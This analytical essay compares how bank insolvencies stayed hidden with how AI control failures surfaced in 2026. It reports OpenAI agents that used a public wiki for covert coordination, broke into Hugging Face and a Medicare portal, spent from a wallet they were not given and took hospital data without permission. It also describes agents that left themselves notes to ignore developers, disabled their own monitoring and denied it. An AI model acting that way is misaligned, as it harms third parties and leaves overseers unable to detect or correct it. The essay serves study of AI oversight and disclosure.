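
### Which gaps can close

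Limited outside access is the easiest of the three problems to solve, because a developer could grant more access or a government could require it, regardless of who pays the reviewers. METR went from reading a single report in October to seeing extensive private data in November. If other researchers could see the evidence too, they could at least look for mistakes like the miscounted survey answer.

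A common unit will take longer. For random faults, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, developers could soon record failures per million tasks and the cost of each in dollars, which insurers could use. A disposition that the model has never had an opportunity to act on has no recorded failure rate, so developers would need to estimate how often the opportunity will arise and what the model would do then.

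Even with complete access and an agreed unit, reviewers might calculate a precise failure rate that holds only in tests, because the model may behave differently when it is being measured. Starting from a real task and changing a few details, as in Anthropic's edited transcript, may reduce this problem because it gives the model fewer clues than an invented scenario. Researchers can also look for the disposition in the model's internal workings, where good behavior during tests is less of an obstacle, though training the next version on what they find could make that test unreliable too.

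## Whether prices and demands for cash force recognition

A bank's creditors can act on its losses without measuring them correctly. A lender with doubts can charge the bank more interest, and a depositor with doubts can withdraw. Banks therefore seem to face two tests that AI developers don't, the price of borrowing and a final demand for cash. Banks did face both tests in the crises of the 1980s and 1990s, but the tests came late. Creditors care about being repaid, and an insolvent bank's creditors often are repaid if a government backs the bank.

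### What lenders charged troubled banks

Cook and Spellman (1994), in *Repudiation Risk and Restitution Costs*, found that thrifts paid a premium on insured certificates of deposit (deposits left for a fixed period), even though full government insurance should have made these equally safe at any thrift. The premium reached 1.87 percentage points in the years before FSLIC's collapse, although the averages they report are 0.79 and 0.54. Savers worried about the insurer as well as the thrift, since FSLIC might break its promise or delay payment. The premium responded to the fund's insolvency, attempts to refill it and efforts to deal with the insolvent thrifts.

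A premium of 1.87 points is worth $1,870 a year on a $100,000 certificate, but we can't infer from it what the saver believed. The premium would compensate him for a 9% chance of failure each year if he expected a failed FSLIC to pay 80 cents on the dollar, or for a chance of about 47% if he expected full payment after a delay that cost him 4% in lost interest.

The higher price did little to stop insolvent thrifts. In the earlier example, the thrift with $95 of deposits lost $2.55 in its first year, and a premium of 1.87 points would raise that to $4.33. Such a cost would lead the owners of a sound firm to take less risk, but a zombie's owners had nothing left to lose, so the extra interest mostly added to what FSLIC would have to pay. Supervisors could still have used these prices as a warning. Brewer and Mondschean (1992) concluded from the premiums on thrifts' uninsured certificates that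 investors had recognised at the time which investments were making thrifts riskier.

Foreign banks that lent to Japanese banks had no formal guarantee, yet for years they charged almost nothing for the risk. Spiegel (2001), in *The Return of the “Japan Premium”*, points out that lenders understood the banks' difficulties well and that people were questioning the solvency of the *jusen* as early as 1992. The "Japan premium", the extra interest that Japanese banks paid to borrow abroad, appeared only when Hyogo Bank failed in August 1995, long after the damage to the banks' finances. Hyogo was the first Japanese commercial bank to fail since the war, and its large creditors lost money. According to Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *Determinants of the Japan Premium*, lenders changed their minds about the government's willingness to protect them.

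Spiegel's explanation of the premium amounts to a simple formula:

premium ≈ chance that the bank fails × share of the loan lost if it does

A 1% chance that a bank fails, with a loss of half the loan if it does, would justify a premium of 0.5 percentage points, about the highest that Japanese banks paid in late 1995. So would a 50% chance of failure with a loss of 1% of the loan. If lenders expect the government to repay everything, the premium is close to zero however weak the bank is. A supervisor's reluctance to close banks also lowers the premium, because a short loan may fall due before the bank closes.

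The premium was also a poor guide to which banks were in trouble. Peek and Rosengren found that until November 1997 all the major Japanese banks paid roughly the same premium, whatever their condition. *Financial crisis and the interbank market* (Akiyoshi, 2021) found that in Japan's domestic market, a bank's riskiness had almost no relationship to the terms on which other banks lent to it before the crisis. During the crisis, riskier banks borrowed less.

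The premium did lead Japanese banks to reduce their lending in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. They had specialised in large loans with thin margins, and Peek and Rosengren estimate that a premium of 0.75 percentage points, if it lasted a year, would have cost them about $1 billion. In Japan, however, the rising premium became an argument against closing more large banks, and for accounting practices that improved reported capital but made the accounts harder to read. It also became an argument for injecting public money, which was more useful. The largest movements in the premium came after banks or securities firms revealed losses they had hidden, so the premium followed recognition at least as much as it forced it.

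### Four ways the delay ended

Home State, an Ohio bank that lost $145 million through one corrupt securities firm, shows how long a guarantee can delay a run. Kane (1987), in *Who Should Learn What From the Failure and Delayed Bailout*, traces the warnings to 1976, when a federal regulator found apparent fraud at the firm, ESM, and blacklisted it. State examiners noticed Home State's exposure in 1980 according to Kane's text, or in June 1982 according to his chronology, so Ohio's officials had three to five years to act. Depositors stayed because a state-sponsored fund promised to cover them in full.

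ESM failed on 4 March 1985. Between 6 and 8 March depositors withdrew more than $150 million from Home State, and Home State's losses exceeded the fund's $134 million. The state then offered $50 million towards a new fund to back almost $4 billion of deposits at the other thrifts, or little more than one cent per dollar. Depositors who compared these figures had good reason to withdraw their money. Six thrifts had major runs on 14 March, and the next day the governor closed all the thrifts that the old fund had covered.

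Kane considers these runs rational because depositors were responding to accurate news. But cash demands were an imprecise test of solvency. By his count, about 20 of the 68 thrifts that remained after Home State were hopelessly insolvent, and the governor also closed the 48 sound ones.

FSLIC's own insolvency lasted longer and ended without a general run. At the end of 1985 it had reserves of $4.6 billion, while 705 thrifts with $358 billion of assets were insolvent by tangible net worth, according to the FDIC's figures. That year's failures had cost about 33 cents per dollar of assets. At that rate, FSLIC's reserves would have covered the closure of thrifts with about $14 billion of assets, or 4% of the assets held by insolvent thrifts.

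Outsiders could see the problem by August 1986, when the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis* that the failure of a small number of these thrifts would bankrupt FSLIC. By the end of that year, FSLIC had a deficit of $6.3 billion. In May 1988, *How to Take Savings and Loans Off the Sick List* (Gattuso and Buttarazzi, 1988) put the potential shortfall at more than $20 billion, despite the previous year's rescue law. By December the deficit was $75 billion.

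FSLIC's shortage of cash helped to prolong the delay. An insurer mostly has to pay when it closes a thrift, so an insurer with no money can avoid the bill by leaving the thrift open. FSLIC dealt with 59 failures in 1987, at an estimated cost of $5.7 billion, and 190 in 1988, at a cost of $46.7 billion, according to the FDIC. Since its reserves were negative, it could cover such sums only by promising to pay later. Savers were mostly content to wait, for a somewhat higher rate of interest, because they expected Congress to honour the guarantee. Congress did so in August 1989, about eight years after interest rates ruined the thrifts.

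In Japan, cash ran out within a month. The first firm to fail in November 1997 was Sanyo Securities, a medium-sized broker. Nakaso (2001), who managed the central bank's response, describes in *The financial crisis in Japan during the 1990s* how Sanyo failed to repay ¥8.3 billion to other financial firms. The sum was small, but nobody had ever defaulted in the market for loans between such firms. After a few calm days, banks grew afraid to lend to each other. The central bank had to step in, and by December its lending through the money market had reached ¥22 trillion.

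Hokkaido Takushoku Bank was already losing deposits. It had bad loans dating from the collapse of the property boom, and a planned merger had broken down in September, partly because the other bank feared losses on those loans. By 14 November, Hokkaido Takushoku could no longer raise enough money, and its failure became public three days later.

Yamaichi Securities, one of Japan's four largest brokers, had hidden its losses better. *Stop the presses and hold the front page* (The Japan Times, 2012) reports that it began moving them to dummy companies abroad in 1992. The journalist Shigeo Abe says that he and his team uncovered the scheme in 1994, partly by reading financial statements, but that his newspaper refused to run the story. On 6 October 1997, managers at the broker told Fuji Bank, Yamaichi's main lender, about the hidden debts, a Fuji executive later admitted (*Fuji Bank knew of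 hidden debts executive says*, The Japan Times, 1997). Fuji took no action. Yamaichi told the Ministry of Finance on 17 November and announced a week later that it would close.

Yamaichi's former chairman says in the Los Angeles Times' *Yamaichi Hid Losses, Ex-Exec Says* that the firm kept silent because it could not have survived disclosure, and that its managers had hoped future profits would restore trust. He may have been right about survival. Yamaichi put its hidden debts at ¥264.8 billion, about 60% of its ¥440 billion of capital, so it was probably still solvent when it closed, but nobody would lend to it any more.

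On 26 November a fourth firm failed and depositors queued at banks around the country. Nakaso thinks Japan's financial system probably came closest to collapse that day. That evening the finance minister and the head of the central bank promised to protect all deposits, including those that banks held with each other. The runs forced the government to act, and by February it had a law that provided ¥30 trillion of public money. But the guarantee also relieved the pressure on the banks that were still open, and officials took until late 1998 to declare two of the largest insolvent.

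Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, had much the same problem as the early thrifts. It had bought long-dated bonds at low interest rates, and then rates rose. SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-Q* (2022), a quarterly report from the bank's parent company, lists bonds carried at $93.3 billion on 30 September 2022 with a market value of $77.4 billion. The $15.9 billion difference was slightly more than the shareholders' capital of $15.5 billion. The difference had been about $1 billion at the end of 2021.

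By the end of 2022 the loss was slightly smaller. *Chart of the week Silicon Valley Bank*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports a loss of $15 billion, shown on the face of the balance sheet, against $16 billion of capital. Whether the bank was insolvent is debatable. More than half of its deposits in September paid no interest, which made them valuable to the bank while market rates were high, provided the depositors stayed.

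Few people reacted to the published figures. Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate it was shocking that the bank's examiners had not appreciated a loss that the bank reported every quarter. Lee (2023) reported in *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter* that the investor William Martin, who was betting against the shares, had warned about the balance sheet for almost two months. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, bets against the shares had been rising since April 2022. But 23 of the 24 analysts who followed the company still recommended buying or holding its shares on 1 March 2023, and its credit ratings were stable.

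On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after that. The two amounts together were about four-fifths of its deposits. State officials closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

| | When the loss was knowable | What ended the delay | Approximate delay |
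|---|---|---|---|
| Home State | 1980–82, to state examiners | A run after ESM failed, March 1985 | 3–5 years |
| FSLIC | 1981–82, from interest rates | An act of Congress, August 1989 | 7–8 years |
| Yamaichi | 1992 to managers, 1994 to a journalist | Disclosure and loss of funding, November 1997 | 5 years |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Autumn 2022, to anyone | A run by uninsured depositors, March 2023 | 4–5 months |

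### Why uninsured creditors end a delay quickly

Insurance explains much of the difference between the thrifts and Silicon Valley Bank. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, while most thrift savers had no reason to fear a loss as long as they trusted FSLIC. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 and its assets would sell for $90. If nobody withdraws before it closes, each depositor loses 10%. If depositors withdraw $50 first, the remaining $50 of deposits must share $40, a loss of 20%. If they withdraw $80, the last $20 must share $10, a loss of 50%. Each withdrawal therefore gives the remaining depositors a stronger reason to withdraw quickly. With a guarantee that everybody believes, depositors expect no loss in any of the three cases and have no reason to rush.

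But uninsured creditors act quickly only once they doubt that they will be repaid. Yamaichi's lenders didn't know about its losses for five years. Silicon Valley Bank's loss had been public for months, but depositors withdrew their money only when the bank announced that it needed capital. Japan's foreign lenders knew that the banks were in trouble but expected a rescue. A demand for cash is a real test of a bank, but the bank can postpone it for years by hiding its losses or finding a guarantor.

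The lack of a guarantee can also lead institutions to disclose information before a crisis. Kane mentions six Ohio thrifts that had no deposit insurance and had to convince customers that they were safe. One publicised that it never made home loans for more than 15 years and required buyers to put up 35% of the price. It gained deposits while state-insured thrifts elsewhere were losing them.

Rescues make later government guarantees more believable. Gelpern argues in *Silicon Rhymes with Savings and Loan (and It's a Ratchet)* that after officials protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, people could presume that the government would cover every American bank deposit, whatever the legal limit. If she is right, a bank in similar trouble may stay open longer because its depositors have less reason to withdraw their money.

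### What insurers price when they refuse to cover AI

An AI developer would face a comparable test if somebody held a claim that the developer could not pay once its model was out of control. Insurers come closest, because they promise to pay for future harm and so have a reason to estimate it now. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, says that more than 60 American insurers had asked that year to exclude AI from future policies, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's proposed wording would exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers only wanted the option to exclude AI, and AIG said it had no current plans to use it.

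The exclusions mostly reflect ordinary commercial risks. CSIS lists losses including a refund dispute over an airline's chatbot, a $25 million fraud that used a faked video, a defamation claim and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Most of these losses have little to do with whether a developer controls its model. Anthropic, for example, would have owed the same amount if its models had always followed instructions.

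One of the insurers' worries does apply to control failures. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single defect could lead to claims from all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford one developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A hidden disposition is such a defect, because every copy of the model would have it. But insurers worry about the total size of the losses, and a harmless-looking error in medical advice would worry them just as much.

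Outsiders also learn less from a refusal to insure than from a price. If an insurer charged one developer twice as much as another, outsiders could ask why. An exclusion for all AI treats careful and careless developers alike, much as foreign lenders charged every Japanese bank the same premium until late 1997. The underlying reason, according to CSIS, is that insurers cannot see which models a business uses, how it uses them, or whether the safeguards it describes exist.

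A few insurers do look more closely. Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. These policies are small, with limits of $25–50 million. They also depend on tests that the insurer understands, so they are better suited to the risk that a mortgage tool makes too many mistakes than to the risks of a general model that may recognise when it is being tested.

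OpenAI reportedly had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025. Developers carry much of the remaining risk themselves or pass it on. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard contract limits what the company owes a business customer to that customer's fees for the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer similar terms. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and an agent destroys records worth $5 million, the customer can recover at most 4% of the loss. Developers protect customers against some copyright claims, but not against cyberattacks by AI or harm from an AI system's autonomous actions, which are the closest categories to a control failure. The limit doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, and they can still sue.

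### Why investors and customers cannot stage a run

Shareholders who lose confidence in a developer can sell their shares to someone else at a lower price, but they can't ask the developer for their money back. A falling share price still matters if the developer needs to raise more money, because new investors will demand better terms or refuse to invest. A developer that spends more than it earns could then run short of cash.

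Investors would be assessing whether they will make a profit. If a developer worth $500 billion had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company, investors should value it about $5 billion lower. The reduction is the same whether the disaster would cost everybody else nothing or $10 trillion, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A fall of 1% is also easy to mistake for an ordinary day's trading. If the shares fell much further after an incident, the most likely reasons would be commercial problems such as lawsuits, new rules or a delayed product.

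Written warnings may not help investors much either. A US company that offers shares to the public must describe its main business risks, but the offering also gives managers a motive to disclose no more than they must. Silicon Valley Bank disclosed its loss to the nearest million dollars, and most analysts still recommended the shares. Investors would have even less reason to act on a general warning that a model might behave unexpectedly, because it contains no such figure.

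An AI customer who cancels a subscription withholds only the next payment, whereas a depositor can demand money already handed over. In the third quarter of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent took in about $1.6 billion of revenue after paying interest, while depositors could demand $177 billion, more than 110 times as much. If a developer lost a tenth of its customers, it would lose a tenth of its revenue and have time to cut costs, but a bank that had to pay out a tenth of its deposits in a day might not survive the week.

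Leaving an AI developer is also harder than moving a deposit. CSIS reports that large companies accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few firms sell the most advanced models. A customer who gets good work may also have no reason to leave, as in the example of the agent that breaks into another firm's database.

Insurance could give customers a stronger reason to stop buying AI. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited. If insurers routinely excluded AI risks, some customers would stop buying, and developers would lose money. But this would hurt every developer, including those with the best control of their models, unless insurers found a way to tell developers apart.

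### How an uncontrolled model can stay profitable

The cash test works on banks because insolvency is a shortage of money. The low-interest loans that made the example thrift insolvent also made it lose money every year. But a model that would misbehave in some rare situation can still earn money by doing useful work for as long as it is deployed.

Suppose a model brings in $1 billion a month and costs $600 million to run. It has a hidden disposition to copy itself to an outside computer but never gets the chance. The developer's monthly profit is $400 million, the same as it would be without the disposition. No unpaid debts accumulate, and an accountant who could see every payment would find nothing wrong.

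Suppose the model's agents also cause 100 incidents a month, each of which costs a customer $1 million. If contracts limit the developer's liability to $100,000 per customer, it pays $10 million and still makes $390 million. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would make $300 million. Full liability would give the developer a much stronger reason to fix the problem, but would not make it run out of cash. Even with full compensation, incidents would have to be four times as frequent or as costly to eliminate the profit.

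Lost sales reveal some control failures, because customers will stop paying for a model that often ignores their instructions. But a model with the goal of staying in use would have a reason to do its job well, so good sales would be weak evidence that it was under control.

Profit and danger may grow together. METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A more capable successor would probably sell better, but it could also do more harm if its developer lost control of it. An insolvent thrift could also grow quickly, but it did so by taking deposits that it would have to repay.

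Governments could create a financial test by making AI companies buy liability insurance, as operators of nuclear power stations must. CSIS discusses this proposal, which came from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Because an insurer would have to pay claims, it would have a reason to inspect a model before anything went wrong, and could raise its price or refuse cover if it disliked what it found. It would still need a convincing way to measure the risk.

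An insurer would also have a financial stake only in losses up to its policy limit. Suppose a disaster would cost $300 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $300 million. The expected harm is $300 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $300,000, so the premium would reflect a thousandth of the expected harm. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. That would help victims, but it would put the government in the position that FSLIC once held, and private insurers would have little reason to look for faults whose losses would fall mostly above their limits.

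## How AI control failures came to light in 2026

Many AI control failures became public in 2026 without an unpaid creditor to expose them. The best-documented ones involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing. Four cases have enough known dates to show roughly how long OpenAI took to discover the failure and how long after that the public learned of it.

### Four cases by date

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents first wrote to it on 24 May. The agents left about 17,000 posts, in which they shared answers to their tasks with each other. A moderator first cleaned up this apparent spam on 2 June, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via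 public wikis* (2026). Somebody using OpenAI's network first visited the site on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day but resumed briefly at the start of July.

The public heard nothing for another ten weeks. In late August, independent researchers from the Nightingale Collective found the posts while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their report on 4 September. The same day, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the episode a day later but did not say when it had learned of it, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

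OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a much fuller timeline of the break-in at Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in one of OpenAI's internal systems. By late May, a team at the company had seen such messages and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. The investigation's leaders did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

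Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the company describing an "unprecedented cyber incident".

The Medicare case is the only one in which outsiders can read some of the correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament in November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency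 responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then described it in a speech at the United Nations, which Hollingworth (2026) reported on 24 September in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. But his own staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, so the company was not responsible for all of the delay in the final fortnight.

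The remaining cases also date from June, but OpenAI published them only in the week of 12 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had learned of three of the four in August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, which OpenAI rated "critical", an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. A second AI model that was grading the agent's work at the time did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

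| Case | Began | OpenAI knew | Made public | Time before OpenAI knew | Time from knowing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May | Unknown; someone on its network visited on 21 June | 4 September, by outside researchers and Reuters | Unknown; 28 days if 21 June | Unknown; 75 days if 21 June |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face, without the cause; 21 July, by OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day |
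| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | At most 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September, day unknown | 12–16 October, by OpenAI | 67–96 days | 12–45 days |
| Two other June cases found late | June, days unknown | August or September, days unknown | 12–16 October, by OpenAI | 32–121 days | 12–76 days |
| Fourth June case | June, day unknown | Unknown | 12–16 October, by OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

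The total delay was 10 days for Hugging Face, 97 for Medicare, 103 for the wiki and about 110 for the wallet. The last three are similar in length but reflect different problems. For most of the wallet delay, OpenAI didn't know what its model had done. If it learned about the wiki on 21 June, it said nothing about what it knew for nearly three-quarters of that delay. OpenAI apparently also knew about the fourth June case before August, and so took at least ten weeks to publish it.

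The nine-day figure for Hugging Face understates the delay because it starts at the break-in. The public waited 70 days from the first note between agents. A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs about seven weeks before the alarm on 19 July, but nobody got the information to the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a quicker response. There is no sign that anyone hid the warning, and a large company can easily fail to pass one on. But "when the developer knew" can therefore mean either when staff saw the evidence or the later date when managers with the power to act on it did.

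### Two accounts of the silence about the wiki

OpenAI said it had classified the wiki differently from Hugging Face. Hugging Face was a security breach at two companies, so it went through the usual process for security incidents. The wiki seemed to be another example of behaviour that OpenAI had already described in its research and in the safety notes for GPT-5.6. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, and it reported such questions in research publications. The company said its approach had changed in 2026 because misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways.

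The people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter gave a less innocent account. Two said that officials kept the episode quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Four said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity more closely, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, and said that the wiki did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face breach because the two were unrelated.

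Both accounts imply that OpenAI knew and did not tell the public, so they differ mainly on the motive. The research explanation is plausible, if incomplete. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats the distinction as real, and notes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit the European Union's reporting categories either.

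But the research explanation doesn't account for why OpenAI had not contacted the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said its operator had spent hours cleaning up. He told Reuters that OpenAI had still not been in touch (Satter and Seetharaman, *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, 9 September). The research explanation is also hard to reconcile with a complaint from Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman. According to Nolan, Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

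Willison finds a deliberate cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. In terms of Kane's gamble, OpenAI had a poor chance of escaping detection. Hiding the episode would therefore have been a mistake, but OpenAI could still have tried, and an almost abandoned German wiki may have seemed obscure enough. The explanation that assumes the least scheming is closer to what Barkett and colleagues call normalisation. OpenAI had seen and written up similar behaviour before, so another 17,000 examples may not have seemed new to its staff. This would clear them of plotting, but it isn't reassuring, because the public was no better informed than if they had plotted.

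### The disclosure page and its deadlines

On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki story broke, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, along with six cases. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve business days if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an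 initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who are overruled when they think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership.

These rules would have made less difference to the four cases than their short deadlines suggest. The Medicare breach involved a foreign government's computer system, so it would probably have gone on the track with no fixed deadline. The deadlines also apply only once somebody has noticed a problem. Even if OpenAI had announced the Medicare breach on the day its security team recorded it, the announcement could still have come 54 days after the event. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the late discoveries were due to a lack of security controls to catch such behaviour and to its models improving faster than it expected.

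The framework could help most with cases like the wiki, where staff knew about an episode but classed it as research. OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing when a case's importance is uncertain. Readers still have to trust its decisions, because nobody outside the company can see which cases employees flagged and managers rejected.

By 16 October, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases. Most were from May or June, and the public generally learned of them months later. Forlini dates the earliest to January, although her September article mentions an example from October 2025, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. That example took about eleven months to become public, the longest delay among the dated ones. The latest case, in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, is from 6 October and was public within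 ten days.

Several of the cases had no victim or witness who could have exposed them. An unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with notes of this kind. Models in another training run left themselves advice on concealing mistakes. The public knows about these cases only because OpenAI looked for them and chose to publish what it found. It also volunteered less alarming cases. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached non-public SEC information.

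In October OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the internal systems meant to catch misbehaviour. One of them later denied having done so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). The agents were doing routine coding work, and *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the reason for their behaviour is still unknown. *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (Radar Digital, 2026), dated 21 October, places both incidents in that month, so OpenAI reported them within three weeks at most.

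That is much faster than in the summer, even though outsiders were unlikely to find this failure. It suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to notice failures and to disclose them. But a few quick cases are weak evidence of a trend, because any October failures that OpenAI was slow to notice would not have come to light by then. A weakened monitor also makes the developer less likely to notice what the agent does next.

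### What the dates support

Two episodes support the view that developers will conceal failures. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after researchers and reporters had exposed it, and a month passed between its record of the Medicare breach and its email to Australia. The Hugging Face announcement is harder to reconcile with that view, because it came a day after OpenAI made the connection. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would also not have searched billions of old runs, though by then OpenAI was under heavy pressure to do so.

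Delays of weeks or months fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that failures will surface early. The delays in the table were no longer than the four or five months at Silicon Valley Bank. The upload from October 2025 took about eleven months to become public, still far less than the seven or eight years at FSLIC. Outsiders also did much of the detecting. Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and the wiki's moderator was deleting posts 19 days before anyone on OpenAI's network visited the site.

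However, customer pressure, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanisms, played no part in exposing these failures. The agents in the table were in training, in tests or in internal use, so there were no paying customers to complain or leave. A hacked company, volunteers, a head of government, anonymous sources and OpenAI's own reviewers exposed the failures.

Much about these discoveries depended on people's choices, which gives some support to the most pessimistic view, that nothing forces failures to come to light. Nobody had to search for agents on obscure wikis, and OpenAI did not have to re-read its logs. If the Nightingale researchers had spent August on something else, the wiki might still be unknown. But the main prediction of this view is that some failures never come to light, and no list of known failures can confirm or refute that.

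The table also lists events, whereas a bank's insolvency is a condition. One of OpenAI's findings does concern a condition. When it re-examined a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it found that the agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often as training went on, and that the training had rewarded this behaviour. The tendency was therefore measurable before the break-in, but OpenAI did not report it until 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in, and might otherwise have had no reason to re-examine the run.

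The failures are also too recent for a full comparison. Most of the known ones began in May or June 2026, so by early December none of those could have stayed hidden for more than about seven months. A five-year delay could not be observed until 2031. Someone studying the thrifts at the end of 1982 would have had the same problem. Every loss from the 1979–81 rate rises that officials had acknowledged by then would have shown a delay of less than four years, and the longest delays were still to come.

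### What the known cases leave out

Even without the calendar problem, an average taken from known failures can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 control failures happen at about the same time. Thirty leave traces on other people's computers, and outsiders find them after three months on average. The other 70 leave no traces outside the developer. The average for the known cases will be three months, but it will exclude those 70.

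That figure would be the same whatever happens to the other 70. If they all come out after a year, the true average is

(30 × 3 + 70 × 12) / 100 = 9.3 months

If they come out after five years, it is

(30 × 3 + 70 × 60) / 100 = 42.9 months

If they are never discovered, there is no meaningful average, and the typical failure is never recognised. During the first year, all three possibilities produce the same list of known cases.

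The way people searched in 2026 makes this a practical worry. The wiki was unusually easy to recognise once somebody had looked. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and the researchers could use the site's edit history to rebuild pages the moderator had deleted. An agent that left a few unsigned lines on a site with no edit history would probably have escaped notice.

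Later searchers mostly looked for activity resembling what had already been found. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours. Satter and Seetharaman found that many of the six sets of investigators they spoke to had also matched text or usernames. This is a sensible way to find related activity, but it can't find agents that behave differently. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who discovered the wiki posts, said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

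Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quotes another of the researchers, who said the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report. So even in a well-studied case, the recorded start date may be too late, which would make the delay in recognising it look shorter than it was.

Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, partly because so many people were examining it. Axios reported that most of the newly found sites have not been traced to any company. Simonnet reported that Anthropic and Meta also missed their own agents' break-ins at first. A developer with no page of incidents may have better control of its agents, or it may have searched less thoroughly.

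Better searching can even make the average delay look worse. In the example, suppose that the developer re-reads its logs and finds 20 of the 70 hidden failures after twelve months. The average for known cases rises from 3 months to

(30 × 3 + 20 × 12) / 50 = 6.6 months

Nothing has deteriorated, and people now know about 50 failures instead of 30. For example, the June cases that OpenAI published in October make its record look worse than if it had never searched. A developer judged by its average delay would therefore have a reason not to look for old failures.

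### How to estimate what is missing

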